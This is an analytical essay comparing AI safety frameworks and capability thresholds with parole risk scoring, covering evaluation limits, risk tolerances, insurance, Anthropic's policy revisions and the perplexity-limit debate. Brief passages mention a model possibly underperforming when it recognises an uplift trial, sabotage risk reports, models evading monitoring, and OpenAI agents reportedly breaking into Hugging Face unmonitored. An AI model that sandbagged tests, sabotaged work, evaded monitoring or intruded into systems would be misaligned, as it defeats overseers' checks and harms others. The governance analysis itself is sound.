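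The tests are much better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it is above one. A model that can't answer textbook questions about growing a virus probably can't guide a novice through the work, so a poor score is evidence that the model is below the threshold. A good score proves little, because a person could pass the same exam and still fail in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges this. It also treats a model's performance in one round of testing as a lower bound on its abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. Even a poor score therefore rules out a capability only with some margin for error.

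When a company can't rule out a capability, it may proceed as if the model had it. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold in such cases, "even in the absence of direct evidence" that they had. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026), which compares developers' rules, gives two examples from 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, but applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4.

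A parole board that reasoned like this would hold every prisoner it couldn't prove harmless, which would be outrageous. The same reasoning is far easier to defend for a model, because extra safeguards mainly burden the company and users whose innocent requests the filters refuse.

But ruling out dangerous capabilities gets harder as models improve. According to Anterola and colleagues, models now score so well on one set of long questions about planning a biological attack that the test no longer distinguishes between them. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for experts. These results don't show that a novice could build a weapon, but the tests can no longer offer much reassurance.

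Trials with people address the real question more directly, though they are small. In Anthropic's trials, participants who had Claude Opus 4 wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of participants without it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the level of 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported these figures without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. The evidence is therefore too imprecise to support a decision that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

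Anthropic has had the same difficulty outside biology, with a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had already promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In effect, Anthropic stopped making this precaution depend on whether it judged that a model had crossed the threshold.

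This reverses the history Feeley and Simon described. Parole officials moved from clinical judgement to statistics as their records accumulated. Developers began with tests that had fairly clear results, and they rely more on expert judgement as their models become too capable for those tests. The nearest parallel in penal practice is the preventive detention in *Salerno*, where judges used more or less clinical judgement to control a danger.

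### When the test measures something else

Both methods can also fail when people use a measurement for a purpose it doesn't suit. Collins uses the medical term "off-label" to describe courts' use of risk instruments in sentencing. Social scientists developed these tools to help prison and parole authorities decide how to carry out a sentence, including which programmes a prisoner needed. The makers of one widely used instrument disavow its use in setting a just penalty. More than twenty American jurisdictions nevertheless give judges such scores, mostly without telling them what the scores are for.

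A risk score that might have helped a prison choose a programme for Paul Zilly probably added six months to his original sentence. Zilly pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to stealing a lawnmower, and the prosecutor recommended a year in jail. The judge saw a high score for violent reoffending, called it "about as bad as it could be", and imposed two years in prison. After an appeal, the judge cut this to eighteen months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

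Developers also use measurements for purposes other than their original ones. A virology exam measures knowledge, and a hacking benchmark measures success at set puzzles, but developers use them to decide whether a product is safe to sell. This is easier to excuse than in sentencing, because no direct measurement exists and OpenAI at least calls its tests proxies. A problem specific to AI evaluation is that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial. Anterola and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the dip at Opus 4.6.

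### The demand for more numbers

Specialists in risk management complain that safety frameworks involve too little calculation, whereas readers of Feeley and Simon might expect critics to complain of too much. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that developers have no defined risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk they commit not to exceed. They contrast this with aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

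Campos and colleagues want developers to start from a risk tolerance, stated as a probability multiplied by a severity, for example less than a given chance per year of a given amount of damage. A risk model would then convert the tolerance into paired test levels, so that if an AI model scores above one level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a matching level on a test of their own. Where nobody can quantify severity, Campos and colleagues would accept a described scenario with a probability attached, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

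Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a harsher version of this criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, though the views are their own. They reviewed five developers' frameworks and found that none provided for assigning probabilities or stated how much residual risk was acceptable. They also found that the frameworks made too little allowance for false negatives, in which tests miss a model's dangerous ability. They argue that a developer should publish a numerical risk estimate even if it is a guess, and they suspect that developers avoid doing so because an honest estimate would alarm investors and governments.

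The versions under review dated from 2023 to March 2025, and developers have since answered some of this. OpenAI now says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, though its published risk tiers describe abilities and contain no probabilities. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Frameworks in general have changed less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they still typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power.

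xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, do set numerical thresholds, but they use benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do and not how likely it is to harm anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer zero per cent for a fully quantitative risk tolerance because its thresholds came with no probabilities.

The demand for numbers asks a developer to state how much risk it will accept, and asks someone to estimate whether it stays within that limit. Only the estimate needs data. A developer could announce tomorrow that it will accept no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 50 people. That limit would be a value judgment, which the public could dispute at once. Critics of risk scores object that numbers conceal such judgments, but publishing a tolerance would make the judgment visible. Campos and colleagues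 think regulators should ideally set the tolerance through a democratic process, which puts them closer to the criminologists on this point than it first appears.

### What the modellers have managed

Estimating the facts is harder, and researchers have made the most progress on cyberattacks because they are so frequent. The basic calculation multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the average harm of a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 per cent, the expected harm is $60 million, so AI has added $40 million.

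Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, from simple phishing to state espionage. Campos and four others who wrote the earlier framework also worked on these models, so they were trying to meet a demand they had made themselves. The team divided each attack into steps and used threat reports and past cases to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then estimated how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

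The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the experts were needed because the links between a model's abilities and actual harm are too complex to map directly. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists but recruited only nine, who each gave up to 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. For the other scenarios, they had a language model play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers.

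In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected harm. The apparent decreases in the other two came partly from the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than the original data supported. In the one scenario where the researchers could compare them, human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. One human expert, asked how much AI would raise a figure, gave an estimate only a third as large as the figure without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is a sensible use given these weaknesses.

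Even for cybercrime the records are poor, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in global harm per year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, releasing the most capable models to the public adds about $68 billion. They supplied many of the other inputs themselves, and they counted no benefit from AI that helps defenders. They therefore make a strong claim only about public release, where the added harm stays above their reference level of $1 billion across the whole range.

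The method fails for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in modern times at effectively zero, and nobody has observed the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. The researchers can still divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to escaping detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. This shows that a model that makes planning easy may add little risk while production and delivery remain very difficult. But the researchers decline to give a number. Every figure in the calculation would be an expert's opinion about something that has never happened, and no later count of outcomes could correct it.

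### What insurers will cover

Insurance offers a practical check, since an insurer who misjudges a risk loses money. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies Berliner's (1982) classic conditions for insurability. Among other things, losses should occur at random, and the insurer should be able to estimate the average loss and the largest possible one.

Everyday AI failures come reasonably close to being actuarial risks. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI failures seen so far. But the market is unsettled. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the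 government to help build a market for AI insurance. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broadly excluding AI from policies could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the most detailed case for insuring AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) have an interest in that conclusion, because the lead author works for a company that underwrites AI and several others work for insurers. They concede that ordinary actuarial methods won't be enough. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve much less capable agents. They propose that insurers use evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial" data, much as they already use tests of a client's computer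 security. If this works, the tests that now help rule out dangerous capabilities could be checked against actual losses, at least for common failures.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters costing less than $50 billion and virtually none above that. They put AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control in the higher range. The largest losses could also occur together, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Actuaries therefore won't price most of the harms that define a safety framework.

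Nuclear power complicates this conclusion. Insurers in the 1970s had very little experience of reactor accidents, yet they estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. Trout and colleagues take this as evidence that good underwriting doesn't need much data. But a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years, a fiftieth of the insurers' rate. The two figures looked equally exact, and nobody could have known which to trust until more reactors had run for longer.

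### Precaution and the charges that survive it

François Ewald, a French theorist of insurance, distinguished risk from precaution. For an insurer, a risk must be calculable and spread across a population. Ewald saw precaution as a different way of thinking, for dangers that people have reason to suspect but can't establish or price. The Canadian criminologist Richard Ericson worried that precaution lets governments use suspicion to justify measures against people that ordinary criminal law would forbid. Neither was writing about AI developers, but the distinction fits a developer that strengthens its safeguards because it can't rule a danger out.

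Ericson's worry has less force here because the suspicion falls on a product. Precaution is weak in a company's hands because nothing fixes how far it should go. A company can readily accept caution that only means adding filters. But at the highest level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, the response is to halt further development until safeguards meet the required standard. A company facing a halt has a strong motive to conclude that its model is below the threshold, and the judgement is subjective enough to allow this.

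Some objections to risk scores depend on the scores being built from actuarial data, so they mostly fail against capability thresholds. Biased arrest records can distort the statistical weights in a risk score, but capability thresholds have no such weights. The base-rate objection also fails because there is no base rate to use in the calculation. Both objections do apply when a developer screens its users. The developer has millions of accounts and can count at least some of its mistakes, so it should be able to say how many of the people it flags are harmless.

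The four charges from the start of this comparison apply to any system that attaches consequences to categories, so the lack of data doesn't rebut them. Slingeneyer argues that penal categories seem objective because they came from statistics. That point needs restating for AI developers, whose categories get their authority from experts and from what OpenAI calls "science-backed evaluations".

The charge that actuarial methods let decision-makers avoid responsibility changes most when applied to capability thresholds. A parole officer could say, with some truth, that the score determined the decision. A developer that reaches a holistic judgement can't attribute it to a formula, because particular people weighed the evidence and decided that it was good enough, and they can be asked for their reasons.

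## Who draws the line, and how it moves

A parole score and a developer's holistic judgement both have to lead to a yes or a no. In the invented parole study, 45 per cent of the prisoners with eight points or more went back to prison. A larger study would make that figure more exact, but the board would still have to decide whether 45 per cent is high enough to keep a man locked up. That decision depends on how bad it is to release a man who goes on to return to prison, and how bad it is to hold one who would not have returned.

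### The price of each mistake

A board can restrain someone who would have done no harm, or fail to restrain someone who then does harm. Call the cost of the needless restraint C and the cost of the missed harm L, and let p be the probability of harm. Restraining has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because it is a mistake only if the person would have been harmless. Letting the person go has an expected cost of pL. The board should therefore restrain when

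pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the cut-off is

p > C / (C + L)

If the board thinks a missed reoffender is nine times as bad as a needless detention, the cut-off is 10 per cent. If it thinks a missed reoffender is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1 per cent. If it thinks a needless detention is ten times as bad as a missed reoffender, the cut-off rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone used that last ratio when he wrote that ten guilty people should escape before one innocent person suffers. A prisoner with a 45 per cent risk of reoffending stays in prison under the first two views and is released under the third, on the same evidence.

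The formula also shows how a given threshold weighs the two errors. A board that detains everyone with more than a 25 per cent risk of reoffending treats one missed reoffender as three times as bad as one needless detention, even if no member has ever thought about it. Sometimes the budget determines the threshold. An agency with enough officers to watch 200 people closely may rank its parolees and take the top 200. If it can afford to watch 300 the next year, another 100 people will be classified as high-risk even if their behaviour has not changed.

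The simple version assumes that restraint always works. If close supervision prevents only half the harm, the board should count only half of L, which raises the cut-off from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. How well a measure works is a factual question, at least in principle, but how many needless detentions are worth accepting to prevent one assault is a value judgment.

Where the cut-off is set also depends on which losses the decision-maker bears. The public blames a parole board when a man it released kills someone, but rarely when it detains a harmless man, since nobody can show that he would have stayed harmless. The board therefore has a reason to set the cut-off too low. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because it loses sales as soon as it delays a release, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

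If needlessly holding a model back would cost its developer $100 million and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the developer should hold back whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds about one in 10,000. But if bankruptcy capped the developer's own loss at $10 billion, and it considered only its own losses, it would release the model unless the probability exceeded about one in 100. Counting other people's losses can also raise the threshold. If the delay also cost patients and businesses $900 million in benefits, the total cost of holding back would be $1 billion, and the threshold for society as a whole would be about one in 1,000.

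In *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (2017), the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin describes how the people who build a risk instrument choose which records to use, what counts as reoffending, which facts about a person to include, and where low risk ends and high risk begins. Eaglin argues that these choices involve judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment. The builders make them largely without legal guidance, and their interests differ from the public's. A judge who reads "high risk" in a report may not know that the builders chose the threshold.

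### The same choice in a safety framework

Safety frameworks mostly express the choice of where to draw the line through adjectives and adverbs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify capabilities that would pose "intolerable" risk without "sufficient" safeguards. Anthropic's weapons threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

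Deciding whether a model "significantly" helps an attacker requires judging how much the help raises the chance of an attack, how bad the attack would be, and how much good the model would do for everyone else. Two careful people could agree about all the test results and still disagree about whether the help was significant, because one worries more about attacks and the other about slowing medical research.

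Vague wording has some merit where the evidence is poor. Anthropic did set a numerical threshold for its trials of weapons planning, a score twice that of participants without the model. That threshold was as much the company's choice as the word "significantly" was, though a number makes it easier to notice if the company changes its mind.

California's legislators were more exact about severity in SB 53, where they set the limits at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. There is no scientific reason to choose 50 over 40 or 100, but the legislators made the choice in public, and voters can remove them. However, the statute covers "foreseeable and material" risks of harm on that scale without giving a probability at which a risk becomes material, so developers still have to decide what probability of such harm is acceptable.

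### Limits on risk and limits on capability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

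They therefore recommend that developers set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an added chance of one in 10,000 per year that a model leads to a successful biological attack. Analysts estimate that a model with a certain laboratory skill would add one in 2,000 without safeguards. The regulator could make that skill the capability threshold and require safeguards that remove four-fifths of the risk. The estimate may be badly wrong, but anyone who disagrees with the threshold can say whether they dispute the tolerated risk, the estimate or the safeguards.

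One argument for setting a risk threshold in advance is that it stops a company from looking at its results and then deciding they are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues admit that it also creates an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. The company is then tempted to adjust the estimate instead of the threshold. This is some improvement, because outside experts can check an estimate more easily than a company's sense of what is tolerable.

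Whoever sets a risk threshold must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to treat uncertainty about both. The first two decisions determine C and L. The third matters because a p of one in 1,000 based on long experience is very different from the same figure based on an expert's guess.

Other industries have faced these decisions. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. With a hundredfold gap between the two figures, even a regulator with decades of evidence doesn't claim that one number separates safe from unsafe. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Prisons get the stricter limit because prisoners cannot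 move away, even though an explosion would be no deadlier to them than to anyone else.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, but governments have so far mostly let companies define them. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people would use a model, which left each company largely free to decide when a risk was intolerable.

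Some critics object that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own tolerances for loss of life, citing an arms race and speculative threats to human existence. They consider this a takeover of decisions that belong to democratic bodies. They want AI to meet the kind of limits that societies settled on for nuclear and other dangerous systems through the risk analyses of the Cold War, especially where armed forces use general-purpose models.

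The critics are largely right about who has been drawing the line, but it is less clear whether that line is too cautious or too permissive. Fear of extinction makes L enormous, which favors restraint even at very low probabilities, while fear of losing an arms race makes C enormous, which favors going ahead. A company that accepts both fears can defend almost any cut-off, and the public cannot tell which fear it acted on.

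### Anthropic's revisions

A company that sets its own limits can also change them. Anthropic's changes are unusually easy to follow because it lists every version of its policy, eight between September 2023 and May 2026, and links to marked-up comparisons for half of them.

| Date | Change | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | To avoid rushed tests of lower quality |
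| March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and separate thresholds for two levels of automated AI research | To clarify when a model needs more than ASL-3 protections |
| May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders fall outside the ASL-3 security standard | None in the notice, which calls the revision minor |
| February 2026 | Arguments for safety and published Risk Reports in place of fixed safety levels | It could not yet specify in advance which tests would settle the matter |
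| April 2026 | A clearer definition of the threshold for accelerating AI research | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| April 2026 | The company's trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers | None in the notice |
| May 2026 | A redrawn threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat of concern more closely |

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after it breached the three-month deadline by finishing one round of tests three days late. It said the delay had let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities. This is a sensible reason for a longer interval, since a hurried tester is likely to underestimate a model, but the company could also have kept the deadline and hired more testers. The longer interval matters more as progress speeds up. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every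 four months, as Trout and colleagues reported in 2026, it grows by about 70 per cent in three months and nearly triples in six.

In the same review, Anthropic disclosed three more lapses. It had replaced some of the tasks its policy named for testing autonomy, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised for growth in the scale of training. The company said its methods could not support confident predictions about such a margin, and it added this limitation to the policy. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

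The insider exclusion of May 2025 is harder to defend as learning. The ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights, already excluded from its scope highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The revision extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general and to any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections. It may well be unrealistic to expect a young company to stop a skilled employee who wants to steal from it. If so, Anthropic had learned something important about its security and should have told the public more prominently than in a footnote.

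The move from fixed levels to arguments has better support. Anthropic's tests for automated research and biology had already become hard to interpret, and a fixed level isn't much use if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. But outsiders could hold the company to a fixed level more easily than to a requirement for strong arguments. The same rewrite also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally.

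Even a clarification can move a line. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of progress, and said the edit did not significantly change the policy. But progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably less than double the rate of progress, and a model would probably reach the threshold later under the reading Anthropic chose.

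The threshold for the most dangerous weapons has become more exact. In March 2025 it covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It was redrawn in May 2026 to cover models that could replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team. An outside expert could much more easily argue about whether a model meets the new threshold. The new threshold is not obviously stricter or looser, because a model might greatly speed up a state laboratory without replacing its best scientist.

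Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules that could delay a model and tightened the rules about what it must write down and who may review it. The new thresholds of March 2025 are an exception. The company may have learned which promises were impractical by trying to keep them, or it may have responded to commercial pressure. Readers can't tell which from the published reasons, because the people who wrote them work for the company that would bear the cost of a stricter rule. Under Braithwaite's scheme for self-regulation, a government agency would have approved each revision or sent it back. Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can now demand a review of a Risk Report, which is a real check on how the company applies its policy.

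### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a metric that would leave less room for changes of wording. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next in a text, its loss is

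−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

and its perplexity, using natural logarithms, is e raised to that loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually quote the loss itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

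Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

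Perplexity has advantages over words like "significantly". It is a number, developers already measure it, and it has kept falling even as models have come close to the maximum score on many other tests. But it covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, can add a great deal of ability without lowering perplexity.

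In a largely favourable commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that pretraining scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted nearly all the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and explained why loss alone is a poor limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using a combined score for general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's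 149, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

The choice of measure affects which companies a limit restricts, much as a parole tool that predicts rearrest flags different people from one that predicts conviction. A company that gets most of its gains from reinforcement learning would find a limit on pretraining easy to accept. Kaplan fears that such a limit would push every company toward reinforcement learning, and thinks that stage is more likely than pretraining to give a model aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

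Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this gap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent) as it did at the frontier of such models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would hold, and companies barred from improving pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

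Kaplan also thinks a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a very capable model that gives any word containing the letter Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new training objective or an odd way of splitting words into tokens was also a trick.

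Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and then use them all at once when it ended, so they would prefer to restrict that research too. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies, misses later stages of training, and has no direct connection to particular dangers.

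Because of that last weakness, even a perfect measurement could settle only so much. Perplexity indicates roughly how capable a model is. It is not p, C or L in the cut-off formula, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Kaplan proposes tracking three other things alongside it: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants more attention to how much AI contributes to building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring them. These measures are more directly related to the danger, but someone would still have to choose a limit for each.

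OpenAI and Anthropic have the expertise to settle much of the argument about measurement between them, but they have no special authority over where to set the limit. Altman and Brockman acknowledge this when they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not explain how society would decide or what a company should do in the meantime.

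## Which harms are counted and which causes are left out

A limit on perplexity, or on any other measure, protects people only from dangers that someone has decided to count. Parole agencies count reoffending. The invented instrument that gave a man one point for having no job would record his unemployment as a fact about him, and its users would not need to ask why the factories near his home had closed. Critics argue that officials take crime as given, estimate who will commit it, and stop asking what causes it. Some consider this a more serious fault than any error in the scores. AI developers are open to the same criticism, both for the harms their frameworks omit and for the causes they do not address.

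### Managing people as they are

Simon described the pattern in *The Ideological Effects of Actuarial Practices* (1988), before he and Feeley applied it to prisons. The paper contrasts two ways of exercising power. Factories, schools and prisons used to watch and train individuals to bring them closer to a norm. Actuarial institutions leave people as they are and arrange costs and opportunities around their differences, which is cheaper because changing people is difficult. In 1988 Simon thought the penal system still relied on the older approach, which is a reason for some caution about how quickly its practice had changed by 1992.

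The actuarial approach also provokes less political resistance, because the members of a statistical category usually share no experience and so seldom organise against it. When a foreman bullies workers, by contrast, they know whom to resent and can resent him together.

Simon's main example was *Manhart*, the 1978 case about a Los Angeles pension plan that charged women more than men. If women drew a pension for 18 years on average and men for 15, a fund paying everyone the same annual sum would spend a fifth more on the average woman. Charging women a fifth more would balance the accounts, and equal charges would favour women as a group. But a woman who died after five years would have paid the higher rate without receiving the longer pension, and the Supreme Court held that federal employment law protected her as an individual. The higher charge didn't insult women, since it implied only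 that they live longer on average.

Simon thought this absence of insult was part of the danger. Critics and defenders of the ruling could both treat sex as a variable in a mortality table, and neither gave much weight to the history of discrimination that had made sex a political matter.

Eaglin later made a similar argument about sentencing. Between 1970 and 2010 the number of people in American state and federal prisons rose from 196,000 to more than 1.6 million, and policymakers of both parties came to favour risk tools as a practical way to reduce that number. The debate then turned to whether the tools were accurate. Eaglin argues in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019) that even an accurate tool takes race, class and power out of the discussion, because it offers a technical answer to a political problem.

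Eaglin also argues that the tools changed the meaning of words people need to object. "Rehabilitation" had meant reform and a return to society, but came to mean managing behaviour through surveillance. Racial justice had been a concern about unequal sentences, but people began to treat the inequalities as natural facts. "Danger" merged with the risk of reoffending, so someone likely to be rearrested for something minor could count as dangerous. The tools' effect on this language is hard to separate from that of harsher politics in the same decades. But the practical case for the tools is also weak, since Eaglin cites a study of Virginia in which they did not reduce imprisonment overall.

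Ignoring causes isn't always a fault. A parole board has to decide whether to release someone, and it cannot create jobs. The criticism applies when an institution or its funder could address the cause, and managing the effects makes that less likely. Both conditions are met when a legislature buys a risk-scoring tool instead of funding job programmes.

### Five criteria for tracking a harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about how the company chooses which harms to cover. OpenAI treats a capability as a "Tracked Category" only if the associated risk meets five criteria, which were partly inspired by Meta's framework. It then tests for that capability before releasing major models and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. The examples in the last column below are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

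| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A harm that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm | A danger nobody has thought of yet |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | A slow loss of trust between neighbours |
| Severe | Death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A shooting on the scale of Tumbler Ridge |
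| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of about 2021 | Biased hiring by software that employers already used in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | A gradual fall in wages that taxes and benefits could offset |

Harms are required to be new, but an old harm counts as new if AI lets a different kind of attacker cause it, or makes it possible at a different scale or cost. The comparison is with tools from about 2021, so a danger can also count as new even if last year's models already posed it.

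Measurability narrows the list more. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked group to Research Categories, a second list for dangers that it studies but has set no thresholds for. A nuclear weapon would clearly cause severe harm, but OpenAI explained that it could not fully study the subject outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, were high. Its models are still supposed to refuse to help with such weapons. The choice is defensible, but it means that under the framework the company gives most attention to dangers it is equipped to measure.

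The second list also includes long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. In 2025 OpenAI judged its account of this threat too immature for tracking. Fifteen months later its agents broke into Hugging Face in this way. The damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severity, and the company was already tracking hacking ability, so putting autonomy on the first list might have changed nothing. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

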